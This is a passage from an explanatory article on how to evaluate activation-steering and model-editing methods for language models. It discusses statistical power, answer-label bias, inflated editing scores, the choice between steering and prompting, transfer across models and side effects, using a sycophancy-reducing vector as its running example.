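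In the first three steps and the last, the team keeps the vector and its strength frozen. Retuning the strength for each benchmark would test the recipe instead of that particular setting. The fourth step always tests the recipe, because a vector from one model has no meaning in the activations of another. The second model therefore needs its own selection set and fresh questions.

A gain of 3 points is small enough that the team will struggle to show whether it has shrunk on a second benchmark. If a fifth of the answers change in each test, the team needs about 3,500 questions per test for 80% power to distinguish a 3-point gain on the first benchmark from no gain on the second, and about 14,000 if the second gain is 1.5 points. A second test that rewords the first test's questions should need fewer, because the two versions share some of their noise. In either case, the team should compare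 the two gains directly, because a significant gain on one test and an insignificant one on the other may differ only by chance.

### New prompts and answer letters

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of this kind in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets of two-option questions. For most datasets they had 1,000 questions and used 40% to build the vector, 10% to choose the layer and 50% for testing.

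They ran each test question at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength they measured how much the model preferred the target answer to the other one, then fitted a straight line through the seven values and called its slope steerability. A negative slope means that steering reduces the model's preference for the target answer. On several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes.

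Part of the cause was a bias towards certain answer labels. A vector could work much better when the target answer was option A than when it was option B, or when it was "Yes" rather than "No". The bias remained even though the researchers had balanced the labels in the data they used to build the vectors. The favoured letter differed between datasets.

Suppose a vector reduces sycophancy by 8 points when the sycophantic answer is A and increases it by 2 points when it is B. The gain on a balanced test is 3 points, but nobody can predict from that figure how the vector will affect free text, where there are no answer letters. A team with a multiple-choice test can detect this dependence on the letter without further testing by reporting the gain for each letter separately.

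Tan and colleagues then added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and applied vectors they had built without those instructions. The datasets generally kept a similar order of steerability, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but average steerability was lower under the new prompts, particularly for Qwen. Vectors also tended to transfer less well when the new prompt changed the unsteered model's behaviour, although this relationship was weak. All of these tests were multiple choice, so they provide no evidence about free text.

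### Letting the model finish its answer

Answer format and scoring can greatly affect the measured success of factual weight edits. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods that change a model to correct one fact at a time, for which earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%. Yang and colleagues edited Llama 2 7B Chat to correct its wrong answers to a set of questions, then asked the same questions again as an ordinary question-answering test would. The average success rate was 38.5%.

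The usual editing test made the task easier. Its questions used the same words as the edit. It used teacher forcing, which feeds the correct answer into the model token by token, so an early mistake can't cause later ones. It also cut the output at the length of the correct answer and gave credit for partial matches.

Yang and colleagues changed these features separately, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 questions. Their comparisons can be arranged in rows, each adding one change to the row above. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, ROME rewrites the weights that seem to store the fact, and WISE adds a separate memory.

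| Test | FT-M | ROME | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 90.8% |
| Task instructions before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 83.8% |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 59.2% |
| AI judge instead of matching tokens | 75.1% | 78.3% | 48.2% |
| Model writes until it stops | 52.8% | 55.6% | 10.8% |

The last change lowered scores the most. The edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it endlessly or added something false. For ROME, this change lowered the score by 23 points with the task instructions and by 48 without them. The effect of one feature can therefore depend on the others, so a team that changes features one at a time should also test all the changes together.

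Under the usual test, average success was 96% to 97% on the researchers' own benchmark and on two older ones, so a new benchmark alone would not have revealed the problem. Under the realistic test, average success was 39% to 56%. When the researchers made 1,000 edits to the same model in sequence, it fell to about 10%, though FT-M still reached 40%.

Inserting facts differs from reducing sycophancy, so a steering team can't assume losses of the same size. But a multiple-choice sycophancy test has a similar weakness, because it scores only one letter and not what the model would have written next.

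### Benchmarks as the sample

If the team claims to reduce sycophancy in general, it is also making a prediction about benchmarks it hasn't tried. The arithmetic is the same as for rebuilt vectors. If the true gain varies between benchmarks with a standard deviation of b, and the team tests B benchmarks with n questions each, the variance of its average gain is about

b²/B + (q − d²)/(Bn)

Only more benchmarks can reduce the first term.

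Suppose the team tests its frozen vector on five other sycophancy benchmarks of 1,000 questions each and measures gains of 4, 2, −1, 5 and 0 points, an average of 2 points.

| What the team treats as the sample | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 questions | 0.6 points | 0.8 to 3.2 |
| 5 benchmarks | 1.1 points | −1.2 to 5.2 |

The first interval is for the average gain on these five benchmarks, while the second is for the gain on sycophancy benchmarks in general and includes zero. The second is wide partly because five results give only a rough estimate of how much the gain varies between benchmarks. On a sixth benchmark of the same size, the measured gain could plausibly be from −6 to 10 points.

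Even the second interval relies on the five benchmarks being a fair sample. Researchers often reuse one another's templates, and two benchmarks with the same template provide little more evidence than one. Likewise, three model sizes from one family aren't three independent tests. The team should leave its original benchmark out of the average, because it used that benchmark to choose the layer and strength.

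Several benchmarks also give the team a new opportunity to pick a winner. It can guard against this with a few rules:

- List the benchmarks and models in the plan before testing any of them.
- Name one main result in advance, such as the average gain over all the benchmarks.
- Report every planned test in one table, including failures and tests that the team abandoned.
- Apply a correction for multiple tests, such as Holm's, before claiming success on a particular benchmark.
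- Exclude a benchmark only by a rule written beforehand, for example if the unedited model is almost never sycophantic on it.

### From one behaviour to many

A method that works for sycophancy may fail for other behaviours. In *AXBENCH* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers. They used 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, they gave the model ten ordinary instructions, chose the steering strength on five and scored it on the other five.

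An AI judge gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. Only one steering method came close, and the researchers had developed it themselves.

Five instructions are far too few to judge a single concept, but the average over hundreds of concepts is much more reliable. The main doubt is whether the ranking applies to behaviour edits, because many of the concepts are topics, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, that a prompt can simply name. Both models also come from the same family.

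Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that the ranking depends on the type of behaviour. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, tested each on 1,000 prompts, and had GPT-4.1 score from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers showed the behaviour. The prompting baseline told the same model who or what to be.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
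| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering slightly outperformed prompting on traits and misaligned behaviour but did much worse on roles that require specific knowledge. These scores don't account for how much steering damaged the answers. Average relevance to the question was 44 with steering and about 80 with prompting, and average coherence was 49 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Under a combined score like the one Wu and colleagues used, steering would probably have scored below prompting in every category.

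The order of the categories is also uncertain. When Bas and Novak searched for the best strength, character types reached higher peaks than personality traits, but the final comparison showed the opposite. They conclude that the type of behaviour helps to predict success, but that the distance between the positive and negative examples doesn't. The correlation between that distance and success was −0.05 across the 50 behaviours.

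### From one model to many

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tests three published methods on models that the methods' inventors hadn't tried. It uses up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

The first method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by favouring tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last. Its inventors had reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Accuracy rose for two, from 26% to 32% for Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% for Pythia 6.9B. It stayed the same for five and fell for three, by as much as 5 points. These are the best results from a search over settings scored on the same test, which should have biased them in DoLa's favour.

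They also found an error in the original scoring, which had treated raw scores as log probabilities. On a second TruthfulQA measure, DoLa had appeared to raise Llama 7B's score from 0.41 to 0.64. With the error corrected, the score with DoLa was 0.52.

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, compress a few worked examples of a task into a vector, so the model can do the task without the examples in its prompt. The tasks included finding antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. Da Silva and colleagues counted how often a vector achieved at least 90% of the model's accuracy with five examples in its prompt. Function vectors reached that level in 20% of model-task combinations with default settings, and in 52% after a search. Task vectors reached it in 35%, although they worked reasonably well on all seven of the larger models tested.

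These results seem to conflict with those of Tan and colleagues, who concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. Across their 40 datasets, steerability in Llama and in Qwen had a rank correlation of 0.77. But such a correlation can be high even if every gain is much smaller in one model, and two models are too few to show how much models vary. Because the methods differ, the failures of DoLa and function vectors don't show that a sycophancy vector would fail, but they do show that a method's success in one or two models is weak evidence that it will work in another.

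### A disagreement about personality

Studies of personality steering disagree about whether vectors work better than P², a prompting method in which the model first writes a description of the trait. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reported that vectors scored 9.60 out of 10 on Llama 3 8B, compared with 9.43 for P². *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025), which used similar vectors, found that P² worked better.

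In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) describe this conflict and report a new comparison on 14 models. Vectors beat P² on open-ended questions in 11 of them, by 3.6% to 16.4%. Combining the vector with the prompt beat either method alone in 13. Blas and Ferrara also worked on the 2025 study, so they were revising their own result.

Feng and colleagues' average advantage of 0.17 points comes almost entirely from two of the five traits. The vectors gained 0.60 points on openness and 0.25 on neuroticism, but almost nothing on the other three. With the five traits as the sample, the average is only 1.5 standard errors from zero.

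Several differences in protocol could explain the conflict:

- **Range of strengths.** Blas and colleagues think earlier searches covered too few strengths. They measured strength relative to the distance between the two groups of activations and increased it until the text stopped being fluent. This is plausible, but they don't report repeating the comparison with a narrower range and everything else unchanged.
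- **Text behind the vector.** They compared six kinds of vector. On open-ended questions, one made from first-person statements had the strongest effect in 89.5% of comparisons. A vector made the same way from "Yes" and "No" answers did so in 1.2%.
- **Token positions.** They added the vector only while the model was writing its answer. Adding it at every token of the answer worked better than adding it at every second one.
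- **Measure.** On a multiple-choice questionnaire, the winning vector came first in only 47.3% of comparisons, and no layers were clearly best. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also found that success on questionnaires, open-ended questions and behavioural tests didn't always coincide.
- **Models.** Vectors won in all ten models from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families but in only one of four Gemma models. A study that used mainly Gemma could have reached the opposite conclusion.
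- **Tuning.** Blas and colleagues searched many layers and strengths for the vectors but used P² as published. They also appear to have chosen the settings and compared the methods on the same questions, though with different scorers, which would favour the vectors.

Nobody has varied these factors separately, so we cannot tell which matters most. The Gemma result shows that the choice of models alone can reverse the ranking within one protocol.

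### Effects on other abilities

The last step of the procedure is to check for unwanted changes. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured these more widely than earlier studies. They defined 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, showing initiative and refusing harmful requests, and found vectors that reliably changed 47 to 52 of them in each of three models. They applied each vector at five strengths to 96 prompts, with four answers per strength. An AI judge scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours.

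Steering one behaviour had a statistically significant side effect in 33% to 50% of the pairs, typically changing 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Much of the pattern came from a single trade-off between longer, more detailed answers and shorter ones. A sycophancy edit could therefore make answers longer or less cautious without failing the team's checks on fluency and factual accuracy.

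Researchers sometimes compare the directions of two steering vectors to predict whether steering one behaviour will affect the other. Ong and colleagues found that such comparisons explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that side effects often aren't symmetrical. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A similarity measure gives the same prediction whichever behaviour is steered, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases.

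Their own method learns from unsteered text how a change at one layer affects later layers. In 68% to 78% of cases, it correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease. A team could use these predictions to decide what to measure first, but they aren't accurate enough to replace the measurement.

A side-effect test must also run with the edit fully active. Feng and colleagues tested a system that chooses its own steering strengths for each prompt and found that accuracy on MMLU hardly changed, but the strengths it chose there were close to zero. The result shows that the system can avoid steering when it isn't needed, but it doesn't show that the vectors are harmless when they are in use.

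### When a narrow edit is enough

An edit can be useful even if it doesn't generalise. A company's support assistant might accept customers' false claims about its products. The company needs an edit that works in that assistant, and may not care how it performs on a philosophy benchmark or in another model. For this company, 1,000 fresh questions from real support conversations would be better evidence than five academic benchmarks.

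Anyone making a narrow claim has to state its limits, including the exact model, system prompt, kind of question, language and answer format. The company could say that its vector reduces agreement with false product claims in its English support chat by 3 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 5.8. "Reduces sycophancy" would be too broad. The company should repeat the test when it changes the model or the system prompt, and it still has to check for side effects on everything else the assistant does. If it applies the edit only to certain conversations, it should explain in the claim how it selects them.

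The limits should also describe a situation that occurs in practice. Few people ask a chat model to choose between A and B, so a gain that exists only in that format is of little use.

A team also has to decide which kinds of question its claim covers before it sees the results. If it tests an edit on five benchmarks, finds it works on only one, and presents it as an edit for that kind of question, it has picked the best of five results. The narrower claim may be true, but the team needs new questions of that kind to confirm it.
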